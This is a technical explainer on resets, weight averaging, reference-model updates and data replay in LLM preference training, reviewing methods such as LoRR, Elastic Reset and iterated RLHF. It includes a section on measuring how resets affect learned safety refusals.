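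### Results on larger models

Larger networks might have enough spare capacity to resist primacy bias. To find out, Liu and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models and averaged their scores on GSM8K and MATH:

| Qwen3 model | Before training | DPO | DPO with LoRR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 | +7.6 |
| 1.7B | 27.2 | 44.9 | 44.3 | −0.6 |
| 4B | 37.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | +1.9 |
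| 8B | 23.9 | 43.5 | 41.1 | −2.4 |
| 14B | 40.1 | 48.0 | 60.5 | +12.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across the range, but LoRR trailed ordinary DPO on two of the five models. The paper may understate its striking result on the largest model, where LoRR scored 69.3 on GSM8K and 54.7 on MATH. Those scores average 62.0, but the paper reports 60.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity affects large models as well as small ones.

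The scores before training suggest that the gain of 12.5 points could reflect better formatting more than better mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model solved only 22.5% of GSM8K, less than half as much as the 4-billion-parameter model. On MATH, the largest model scored 15.9%, below the smallest model's 20.5%. A larger model is rarely so much worse at arithmetic than a smaller one in the same family. More likely, it solved many problems but gave the answers in a format that was not scored as correct, or failed to stop after answering. Training can correct such faults quickly, and the SFT loss is well suited to teaching a consistent layout.

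Ordinary DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 64.3 to 51.5, while LoRR raised it to 69.3. LoRR may have prevented the damage seen under DPO, but repeated training is an unlikely cause of that damage because it occurred in a single pass over the data. Testing LoRR without the reset would be necessary to tell whether the reset prevented it.

### Dormant neurons and distance moved

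Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of lost plasticity inside the models. On Llama, the share of dormant neurons rose from 7% to 59% during ordinary DPO. This is surprising because Sokar and colleagues traced dormancy mainly to moving targets, while DPO's labels stay fixed, and because such a short run barely changes the weights.

One possible explanation is the way dormancy is defined. A neuron's score is relative to its layer's average, so it can become dormant when other neurons grow more active. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons with an average activity of 1, and one of them rises to 1,000. The layer's average becomes 11, and every other neuron's score falls to 0.09. With a threshold of 0.1, the layer is now 99% dormant, even though those 99 neurons respond as before. Llama's neurons also use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so one with low activity can still receive a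 gradient and recover. In the main experiment, Llama's average was slightly higher after ordinary DPO than before it, which would be odd if more than half of its neurons had stopped contributing.

In Qwen, the share of dormant neurons fell back during DPO without any reset. If dormancy caused the loss of plasticity, Qwen should have needed LoRR less than Llama. The comparison with KL penalties fits that prediction, but with only two models it could easily be a coincidence.

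By step 200, the parameters had moved the same distance with and without resets. This is evidence against the idea that LoRR works by keeping the whole model close to its initial policy. It is consistent with the drift bound, which covers only the output projections. The output projections may be too small a share of the network to affect the total distance, or training may quickly move them back after each reset.

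Liu and colleagues propose that future versions adjust the reset strength and the number of replays during training, using measures such as the share of dormant neurons. Under that rule, Llama would get strong resets, while Qwen might get fewer resets as its dormant share fell, whether or not it was still learning well. A developer would need to check that the dormant share predicts how quickly a model learns from new preference pairs before relying on such a rule.

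## Which earlier state to reset to

LoRR always moves the model back towards the initial policy, but a developer could choose a different trained state. The best choice depends on what has gone wrong. Moving the weights back reduces drift, where training has taken the model so far from its starting point that it exploits the reward model or loses old skills. If the model has instead stopped improving although better responses are still within its reach, replacing the reference model with a newer one can get it learning again, but also lets it drift further.

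| State after the reset | What the model keeps | What it loses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | Pretraining and SFT | All preference training so far | Repeating that training |
| Running average of recent weights | Most of its preference training | The latest changes | One more copy of the weights, updated throughout |
| Last round's model | Everything, including mistakes | Nothing | None |
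| Current weights, new reference model and optimiser state | Everything in the weights | Its tie to the old reference, and the optimiser's running averages | Recomputing any stored reference probabilities |

Resetting to the initial policy often requires no extra copy of the model, because the developer already has one as the reference model. An extra copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

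### Where to start each round of RLHF

In iterated RLHF, a developer collects new preferences on the latest model's responses, retrains the reward model on them and then trains the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, simulated this process to compare three starting points for the language model. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human labellers. Proxy reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters learned from its labels, and a 410-million-parameter language model trained against the proxies. The gold model also scored the final responses, which showed when the proxy's score no longer matched the "true" one.

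Each of the four rounds added labels for 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy for five epochs and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Nearly every setting had eight random seeds. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the language model could easily over-optimise. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200.

The first option starts every round from the SFT model, as Bai and colleagues had done. The second continues from the last round's model. The third interpolates between the last round's starting point and its result:

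start_k = (1 − η) · start_(k−1) + η · result_(k−1)

Suppose each round raises a certain weight by 4 units from wherever it starts. With η at 0.5, the options lead to very different total changes. The table includes LoRR's rule for comparison:

| Start of each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Halfway back to the initial policy (LoRR) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
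| Halfway back to the last round's start | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Last round's model | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Restarting from the SFT model each round was the most robust option. Runs that continued from the last model over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled preference data the same way but restarted from the SFT model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, as the model's answers became too uniform. Interpolation improved steadily, but it could not rescue badly over-optimised runs and did not catch up with restarting from the SFT model.

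A fresh start discards the language model's progress but keeps the preference data, much as a reset agent keeps its replay buffer. Training each new proxy reward model on the data from all rounds so far gave the best results. Over four rounds, this means training on a total of 10,000 instructions per epoch, compared with 4,000 if each proxy uses only the newest data. Averaging the old reward models or combining their scores required less training but was less effective, although combining scores came close to matching it with the larger proxies.

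Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Loss of plasticity in the language model cannot explain this plateau, because every round started from the same SFT weights. The proxies had come closer to the gold model, so there was less for new labels to correct. Each round also had only 6,000 steps to regain the previous round's progress and add to it, which may be part of what Wolf and colleagues mean by calling resets to the SFT weights less flexible. They suspect that interpolation could match or overtake these resets after more rounds, and interpolation did improve considerably with the larger proxies.

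### Returning to a running average

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, uses two earlier states. During training it maintains a running average of the model's weights:

θ_avg ← d · θ_avg + (1 − d) · θ

At regular intervals, training resets the model to the averaged weights and the average to the initial policy. The model loses its latest changes but keeps much of what it learned earlier, so it recovers quickly.

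The effect of a reset depends on the interval between resets. After n updates, the initial policy's share of the average is dⁿ. With d at 0.99, that share is 37% after 100 updates but less than 1% after 500. Frequent resets therefore pull the model strongly towards the initial policy, as LoRR's resets do. When resets are far apart, each one undoes roughly the last hundred updates' worth of movement, and the model can keep drifting from one interval to the next.

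The method was meant to reduce drift. Models trained with it reached higher rewards with less drift in the same number of steps, both on a small translation task and on writing positive film reviews. It also improved a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B. These results show a better balance between reward and drift, which can happen without any change in how well the weights can learn.

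Later evidence on running averages is mixed. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, used one as a baseline in training three models with DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, it changed win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, by −0.10, +1.24 and +0.34 points. The models' average scores on other benchmarks hardly changed.

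### Reward against retained ability

A developer can also average the weights only once, after training. The usual aim is to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of older abilities during preference training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Yong Lin and colleagues measured this tax on OpenLLaMA-3B. They repeatedly sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

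When the weights from before and after this training were averaged, giving the earlier model a larger share restored old skills but lowered reward somewhat. Averaging gave a better compromise between old skills and reward than nearly all the other methods tested: stopping early, penalising distance from the initial weights, restricting the updates to low-rank matrices and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs.

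The effect of averaging varied by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the third of the network nearest the input, both the reward and the old skills improved. They suggest that preference training and older tasks share basic features, such as representations of words, and that combining two models that learned different versions of these features reduces errors. A refined version, with a separate mixing proportion for each third, raised Zephyr's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9.

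They recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Their formula multiplies the trained model's weights by this ratio, so the result would keep only a fifth of what preference training changed. That seems unlikely to leave the reward intact. A developer should check which model the ratio applies to before copying the setting.

Lu and colleagues found that one-off averaging could remove all the benefit of preference training. The table gives each model's average score on 12 ability benchmarks and its AlpacaEval win rate. OnDARE is Lu and colleagues' own method.

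| Model and measure | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO, then averaged with the SFT model | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, abilities | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 4.79 | 3.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, abilities | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 10.71 | 11.66 | 10.01 | 11.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, abilities | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 22.92 | 24.10 | 24.12 | 25.67 |

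Averaging pushed the win rate below its pre-DPO level on both Qwen models. On Llama, the win rate did not fall that far, but the ability score fell below its starting point. These models had little to gain from averaging, since DPO had not lowered any of their average ability scores. DPO had lowered scores only on certain skills, such as reading comprehension in the smallest model.

OnDARE did better on every measure in the table, but this is weak evidence for frequent resets. At each update, it discards a random part of the optimiser's step and adds a tiny fraction of the change that SFT made to the pretrained model. This pushes the model further in the direction of SFT rather than returning it to the SFT model. With a fraction of 0.0000005, the setting that gave the smallest Qwen model its best ability score, a thousand updates add at most 0.05% of the original SFT change. Much of the benefit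 may come from discarding parts of the updates, although doing so without adding the SFT change worked less well in the main comparison.

Lu and colleagues also tried merging once every K updates, with K between 5 and 200. As K grew, scores on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, fell towards those of ordinary training, while the ability scores fell less. This suggests that developers using their method should merge often. LoRR's reset follows a different rule, so its best interval could be quite different.

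### Moving the reference model instead of the weights

A flat benchmark score does not show whether a run has drifted or stalled. *RLoop* (2025) compares pairs of checkpoints from RLVR and counts the validation problems that only the later one can solve and those that only the earlier one can. If a model gains 8% of the problems and loses another 8%, its score stays the same although it is still learning. *RLoop* reports this simultaneous learning and forgetting and uses it to explain why performance stagnates. In such a run, moving the weights part of the way back might recover the lost skills, but replacing the reference model would not.

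If a model is learning to solve few new problems and forgetting few old ones, the KL penalty may be holding it back. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long reinforcement learning runs in which improvement levelled off and the KL divergence from the reference suddenly rose. In another run, the score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. The remedy in both cases was a "hard reset" of the reference model and the optimiser's state, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and returns the penalty to zero. But if a score has just collapsed, the new reference should come from before the collapse, or the penalty will keep the model close to its damaged state.

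A fixed reference can limit progress. Suppose the reference model answers the pen problem correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), or about 7.4, so training against this reference can raise the probability of a correct answer to 65% at most. If the developer makes the new policy the reference and trains again, the probability rises to 93%, and a third round raises it to 99%.

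The same calculation shows what the developer gives up. If every round reaches its optimum and the rewards stay the same, the policy after n rounds is:

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(n · r(x, y) / β)

A single round with the penalty divided by n would produce exactly the same policy. Three rounds at β = 0.5 therefore allow as much drift as one round at about 0.17. The extra drift is welcome when the reward comes from an automatic check that is always right, but with a flawed reward model it gives the language model more room to exploit the flaws.

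Reaching that policy in small stages can still be much easier than reaching it in one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study a failure they call coverage collapse, in which the best response becomes extremely unlikely while the average reward rises. Suppose a model writes an excellent answer 10% of the time, a decent one 70% and a bad one 20%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.73. A policy-gradient step changes each answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, in proportion to:

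π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

The gradient is 0.119 for the decent answer but only 0.027 for the excellent one, because the model rarely writes the excellent one. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the excellent answer is less likely than before, so the model samples it less often and its gradient shrinks further.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can make learning exponentially slow even if the initial policy needs only about six attempts to find the best response. A penalty tied to the initial policy does not prevent it, because the penalty must be weak for the model to get close to the best policy. They propose using a strong penalty and repeatedly moving the reference to the latest policy. Each round then has to make only a small improvement, and together the rounds can reach the optimum. They cite the 2025 project ProRL and DeepSeek's training as examples of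 reference resets in practice.

The slow case in the proof has a separate parameter for every response and uses exact gradients. It has no neurons that could become dormant or features that could become redundant, so learning can stall without any loss of plasticity. The positive result covers models that learn on top of fixed pretrained features. It also assumes that the reward is correct, so it doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

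*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* reports that updating the reference during DPO and similar training reduces over-optimisation, and that models perform well even far from the initial reference. This seems to conflict with the calculation above, but training on a fixed dataset rarely reaches the optimum that the calculation assumes. Part of the benefit may also come from reducing the weight of mislabelled pairs. In the earlier example, the 5% of pairs that were mislabelled came to hold 74% of the total weight. A new reference returns every pair to a weight of one half, so their share falls back to 5%. But the correct pairs also start changing the model again, and with enough resets it could still move too far.

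### Resetting the optimiser

*Scaling Up RL* resets the optimiser together with the reference, so a recovery could come from either. Other evidence suggests that the optimiser's old running averages are rarely the main problem. Nikishin and colleagues found that clearing them made almost no difference to agents. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tests this on agents that learn first from a fixed dataset and then from their own experience. In six settings where the second phase failed without the old data, clearing Adam's averages at the switch recovered no performance.

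Resets help when developers store the optimizer's running averages at low precision to save memory. If a stored value can change only in steps of 0.01, an update of 0.002 rounds to zero and the average stops changing. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) recommends resetting either periodically or when too many values have stopped changing.

An optimiser reset takes almost no compute, but the first updates after it can be large and noisy. On the first step, Adam has only one gradient to average, so it moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however noisy that gradient is. Restarting with a low learning rate keeps these early updates small.

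### What a reset can do to safety training

A reset towards a checkpoint from before safety training may undo part of that training. Suppose a model refused a certain harmful request 12% of the time before safety training and 98% afterwards. If the log-odds of refusal change linearly with the weights, moving the weights halfway back lowers the refusal rate to 72%. The real relationship may not be linear, but a small loss on mathematics benchmarks would not reveal a change like this.

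How much safety behaviour a reset puts at risk depends on the order of training. LoRR's test models had already been through instruction tuning, so its resets keep any refusals learned by then but would weaken those learned during preference training. Rejuvenation moves the model halfway back to the pretrained base, so it could also weaken refusals learned in SFT. Resetting only the reference removes no learned behaviour at first. But once a later model becomes the reference, the penalty no longer keeps the model close to its original safety behaviour, which can then weaken from round to round.

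Some research suggests that models easily lose safety behaviour even without a reset. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses the term "elasticity" for the tendency of aligned models to return towards their pretrained behaviour. It argues that further training changes how compactly a model could encode each of its training datasets, in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 100,000 times as large as the safety data, the effect on the safety data is 100,000 times as great. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some fine-tuning examples do more damage than others, especially those on which the model's predictions are furthest from the training targets. Because a model continues to train after each reset, it could lose refusals both through the reset and through the training that follows.

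The experiments on resets and averaging give little evidence of how large the effect is. Liu and colleagues tested LoRR on mathematics and MMLU-Pro, and Lu and colleagues used benchmarks of ability and general chat quality, none of which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Lin and colleagues came closer by training OpenLLaMA-3B on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its reward fell as they gave more weight to the earlier model, but a single reward score cannot show how much of that fall was a loss of harmlessness.

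A developer can measure how much a reset weakens refusals by recording the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests before each reset, right after it, and at the end of the next training round. Comparing the first two rates gives the immediate loss, and the third shows whether training has reversed it. The developer also needs a matching set of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. If refusals of harmful requests drop and stay down, the developer can instead reset to a checkpoint saved after safety training.

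## Mixing the initial data back in

Liu and colleagues designed LoRR to stop a model from overfitting its first preference data, but LoRR keeps training the model on those data. This doesn't contradict its purpose, because keeping old data available is different from spending most of the updates on them. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained heavily on its first transitions never recovered, but the agents that were reset needed a buffer full of old transitions to relearn what the reset had erased.

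How often a model trains on each old example depends on how many old examples there are, as well as on their share of each batch:

repeats per old example = s · U · b / N

- s is the share of each batch that comes from old data.
- U is the number of updates.
- b is the batch size.
- N is the number of old examples.

Suppose a run makes 188 updates with batches of 128, and half of each batch is old data. If the old half comes from all 8,000 original pairs, the model trains on each of them about 1.5 times. If it comes only from the first batch of 128 pairs, the model trains on each of those 94 times, nearly half the 200 repeats in the language-model priming experiment.

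Old data help most when they contain something the model cannot produce, such as a correct solution to a problem it usually gets wrong. They can do harm once the model can produce something better. Suppose the original answer to the pen problem reaches £8 after a page of repeated addition, and the model has since learned to do it in two lines. Training the model to reproduce the old answer would make its working worse. But the old answer is still useful as the preferred answer in a preference pair, because it is better than an answer of £24.

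### Three ways to mix in old data

OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT in 2022, because PPO had made the models worse at public language benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls this version PPO-ptx. It maximises:

E[ r(x, y) − β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_θ(z) ]

Here y is a rollout, r is the reward model's score, z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets the weight of that text. The extra term made little difference to which responses labellers preferred. It was meant to prevent forgetting, and pretraining text contains no preference labels, so this practice is the least relevant to reusing preference data.

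A developer can instead add an SFT loss on the preferred response to the preference loss:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x)

This is now a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with example code for TRL, a popular training library, and sets α to 1.

The remaining method mixes old preference pairs with pairs made from new rollouts. If ℓ is the loss on one pair and ε the share of old pairs, the total is:

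L = ε · E_old[ℓ] + (1 − ε) · E_new[ℓ]

LoRR combines old pairs with an SFT loss, and changes the proportions of both from one replay to the next.

### One pair under both losses

Both losses raise the preferred response's probability by raising the model's score for each of its tokens. If a token has probability p, the response has n tokens and the SFT loss averages over them, the two losses push that score up with strengths of:

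SFT: (α/n) · (1 − p)

DPO: β · σ(−m) · (1 − p)

The DPO push contains the pair's weight, σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. The SFT push has no such factor. Suppose the £8 answer has 50 tokens, all with the same probability, and that α is 1 and β is 0.1:

| Stage of training | Probability of each token | Margin | DPO push | SFT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 |
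| The model ranks the pair correctly | 0.75 | 4 | 0.00045 | 0.0050 |
| The model has nearly memorised the answer | 0.98 | 5.3 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

In the second row, DPO has widened the gap between the answers while making each token of the £8 answer slightly less likely. Over 50 tokens, this makes the whole answer about 25 times less likely. The gap can still widen because DPO lowers the probability of the £24 answer (not shown in the table) by an even larger factor. DPO's push on the £8 answer has fallen by more than 95%, but the SFT push has grown by a quarter. The SFT loss therefore keeps training the model on a repeated pair after DPO has almost stopped, and its push becomes small only when the model has nearly memorised the answer.

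This persistence is useful if the answer is good, but harmful if the pair is mislabeled. In that case, the SFT loss trains the model to write £24, and it pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. If the model gives the token "24" a probability of 0.02, the push on it is about 0.02, four times the push on each token in the second row.

### What the SFT loss adds to DPO

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested the combined loss on Llama-2-70B-Chat with about 7,500 GSM8K problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and they paired correct solutions with wrong ones. They also added the human-written solution to the correct set, so that every problem had at least one good answer. The table shows the results of one round:

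| Training | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with an SFT loss | 73.1 |

The gain of 11.3 points over DPO is far too large to be sampling error. Running SFT first did not have the same effect, so the two losses need to be applied together. The correct solutions became less likely during training with DPO alone, but more likely when the SFT loss was added. SFT alone also made the wrong solutions more likely, probably because they share much of their wording with the correct ones.

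This experiment does not show that the SFT loss preserves plasticity. The model made fewer than one and a half passes over its pairs, so the loss helped without heavy repetition. Over four rounds on the same problems, accuracy rose by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of prompts limited further progress. Each round continued from the previous model, so lost plasticity might also have slowed progress. They did not test this by training a fresh copy on the later pairs.

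A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a problem. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a model trained with a variant of DPO kept improving over several rounds while both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. The paper still adds an SFT loss to guard against rapid changes in the model's outputs.

### Why the SFT loss may limit over-optimisation

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Zhihan Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to include the SFT loss. In its simplest example, a model can give only three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so its average reward is 0.675. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beats b.

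A model can minimise the DPO loss by never writing b, but the loss doesn't determine where b's probability goes. For example, the model could write a half the time and c the other half, which lowers the average reward to 0.5. Adding an SFT loss on a rules this out, because only a model that always writes a minimises both losses.

In the general case, they look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well:

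max over π, min over r: { L(r) + η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y_w) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ] }

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward function r, y is a response from the policy, and η sets how pessimistic the method is. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Under certain conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places, so the policy now maximises its reward for a given r.
2. The best policy earns β log Z(x) after the penalty, which leaves β log Z(x) − r(x, y_w) inside the expectation.
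3. The equation that DPO uses to express reward in terms of the policy turns this into −β log π(y_w|x), plus a constant.

The result is the DPO loss plus an SFT loss with weight ηβ. Zhihan Liu and colleagues prove that the original method performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses are well covered by the data, with an error bound that halves when the number of pairs quadruples. The proof assumes that the dataset is fixed and the optimisation problem is solved exactly. It supports using the SFT loss to protect against over-optimisation, but it does not cover repeated rounds or a network that has become harder to train.

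Their experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models produced smaller gains than Pang and colleagues found. The SFT loss kept the probability of the preferred responses higher, and GPT-4 favoured the resulting models over ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons. With only 150 comparisons per model, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. The models also scored higher than ordinary DPO on two chat benchmarks, though one model gained only 0.15 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length.

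### No single mixture suited both models

Liu and colleagues tried fixed mixtures before they chose LoRR's schedules. They trained Llama3.2-3B and Phi3-mini with DPO, varying the share of new rollouts in some runs and the weight of the SFT loss in others, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH. Llama gained from its own rollouts, while Phi3 needed SFT on prior data. They also mention that initial experience had a negative effect, but don't make clear which runs they mean.

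Their ordinary runs with fresh rollouts fit this pattern. Three rounds raised Llama's GSM8K score but lowered Phi3's scores, from 52.8 to 51.9 on GSM8K and from 21.8 to 19.9 on MATH.

They suggest that Llama had learned more mathematics in pretraining and so could write better solutions to learn from. The starting scores only partly support this. Phi3 started behind Llama on four of the six benchmarks, but it started 15 points ahead on GSM8K, and its own rollouts did not help there either. The reward model may also have judged Phi3's solutions less reliably, or those solutions may have varied too little to make informative pairs.

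Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture should change during training, but their trial shows only that the two models needed different mixtures. A developer could provide these by choosing a fixed mixture for each model. LoRR uses the same schedule for every model, so it does not adapt to this difference. The exact weight of the SFT loss may also matter little within LoRR. When Liu and colleagues varied its maximum from 0 to 1 on Llama, GSM8K scores stayed between 42.1 and 43.2 and MATH scores between 36.8 and 38.0.

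### Fresh responses and forgetting

Old responses can also cost a model some of its other abilities. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT with GRPO on four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one task and measured how much its average accuracy fell on the others, which included mathematics and safety tests. The SFT responses came from a larger Llama model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

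| Target task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with GRPO | Loss elsewhere with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so its features were removed one at a time. Removing the KL penalty left forgetting about as low as before, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare each reward with a group average, learned less but also forgot little in most cases. This is evidence against the 2025 proposal by Lai and colleagues that GRPO prevents forgetting through the way it compares rewards. The remaining explanation is that both algorithms train the current model on its own responses.

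Chen and colleagues then tested how recent those responses need to be. SFT on correct responses from the initial policy still caused severe forgetting. When the current model generated new responses at the start of every epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of ordinary SFT. Training on the model's own responses therefore isn't enough to prevent forgetting if the model has changed a lot since generating them.

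They illustrate a possible reason SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning, using a distribution with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT has to cover all the new data, so it stretches the new peak and takes probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning can move the new peak to fit the task without changing the old one. If the model starts with only one peak, SFT forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning, so the explanation depends on language models being more like the two-peak case.

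These results are a reason to be cautious about the SFT loss in LoRR, especially when the initial policy wrote the original responses, as in the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But Chen and colleagues used a default SFT learning rate of 0.0001, 200 times the rate Liu and colleagues used with DPO. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the rate to 0.00001 was enough to reduce forgetting, though the model also learned less of the target task.

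### When old responses are good enough

Fresh responses matter most when the best answers are ones the model rarely gives. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), using two artificial rewards. When the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference model seldom wrote, training on more recent rollouts led to faster learning and better results. When it favoured responses of average length, the age of the rollouts made little difference.

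Tajwar and colleagues also tested the effects of data age and repetition separately. They made the data older by generating a larger batch and going through it once, and repeated data by making several updates on each response. With the reward for short responses, PPO learned more slowly from older data but did about as well with eight updates per response as with one. A method that applied SFT to the best of several responses improved with two updates per response but got worse with too many.

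They attribute the difference to PPO's limit on how far the model can move from the policy that generated a response. SFT has no such limit, so it keeps pulling the model back towards the older policy. That makes the SFT loss riskier than the preference loss on old data, although an answer's length is much simpler to learn than mathematics.

### Replaying old rollouts

Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways of storing rollouts for later use in RLVR. *RLEP* (2025) is the closest to a reset agent with a full buffer. It trains a model until it stops improving, collects its reasoning, then restarts training from the model's initial weights and mixes the collected reasoning with new rollouts. It reports that the collected reasoning makes learning faster and steadier, while the new rollouts maintain exploration.

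Most other methods replay rollouts within a single run, so they have to deal with responses written by earlier versions of the model. An algorithm can correct for this by weighting each old response by its current probability divided by its probability when it was written. For long responses, that ratio can become extreme. If each of 200 tokens has become 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000, and one old response could dominate the batch. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that such corrections often make training unstable or inefficient, and that current approaches still rely mainly on fresh data.

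In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) limit the problem by discarding rollouts above a certain age. They add old rollouts to each batch without removing any fresh ones, and mainly choose those whose rewards differed most from their group's average, because the model learns most from them. With three sizes of Qwen3 model, this method did better than ordinary GRPO and simple replay on five mathematics benchmarks.

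Another method, *ExGRPO* (2025), stores reasoning from partially correct sets of rollouts and sorts it by how often the model succeeded. This selection matters because simply reusing old samples can hold back improvement, as *Buffer Matters* (2026) warns. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that replaying successful reasoning speeds up learning, but that the reasoning may suit the model less well as the model changes.

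DPO can use old preference pairs without a probability ratio between the current policy and the one that wrote the responses, and the £8 answer remains better than the £24 one however much the model changes. But if the model no longer writes anything like either answer, it learns little from the comparison about the mistakes it makes now.

### How much old data to use

A simple calculation shows how old responses can hold a model back. Suppose 60% of the original preferred responses contain needless repetition. In each round, the model trains with an SFT loss on a mixture of these and its own best responses, until it repeats itself as often as the mixture does. Suppose also that choosing the best of several new responses halves the rate of repetition. If the current rate is q and the share of old responses is s, the next rate is:

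q_next = 0.6s + (1 − s) · q/2

The rate settles at 40% when half the data is old, 24% when a quarter is, and 11% when a tenth is. Without old data, it falls towards zero. Real training would not fit the mixture so closely, but the old responses would still limit how far the model could improve. DPO alone sets no such limit, because it does not train the model to reproduce the preferred response.

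The best share of old data can still be well above zero. If the reward model favours repetition, choosing the highest-scoring rollout makes repetition more common, and old pairs with human labels can counteract this. Old responses offer less protection if the initial policy wrote them. Liu and colleagues found that, without the SFT loss, the results of mixing in initial data depended heavily on the quality of the initial policy's rollouts.

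A developer could also choose which old responses to keep problem by problem, instead of setting one share for the whole dataset. If the model solves the pen problem in all five attempts, its new responses can replace the old ones. If it fails a problem about average speeds five times, the original solution is the only good answer available, so it should stay in the SFT loss. The share of old data would then fall as the model improved. This works best where an automatic check can recognise a correct answer. Elsewhere the developer has to rely on the reward model, which may score a new response that exploits its errors above a good old one.
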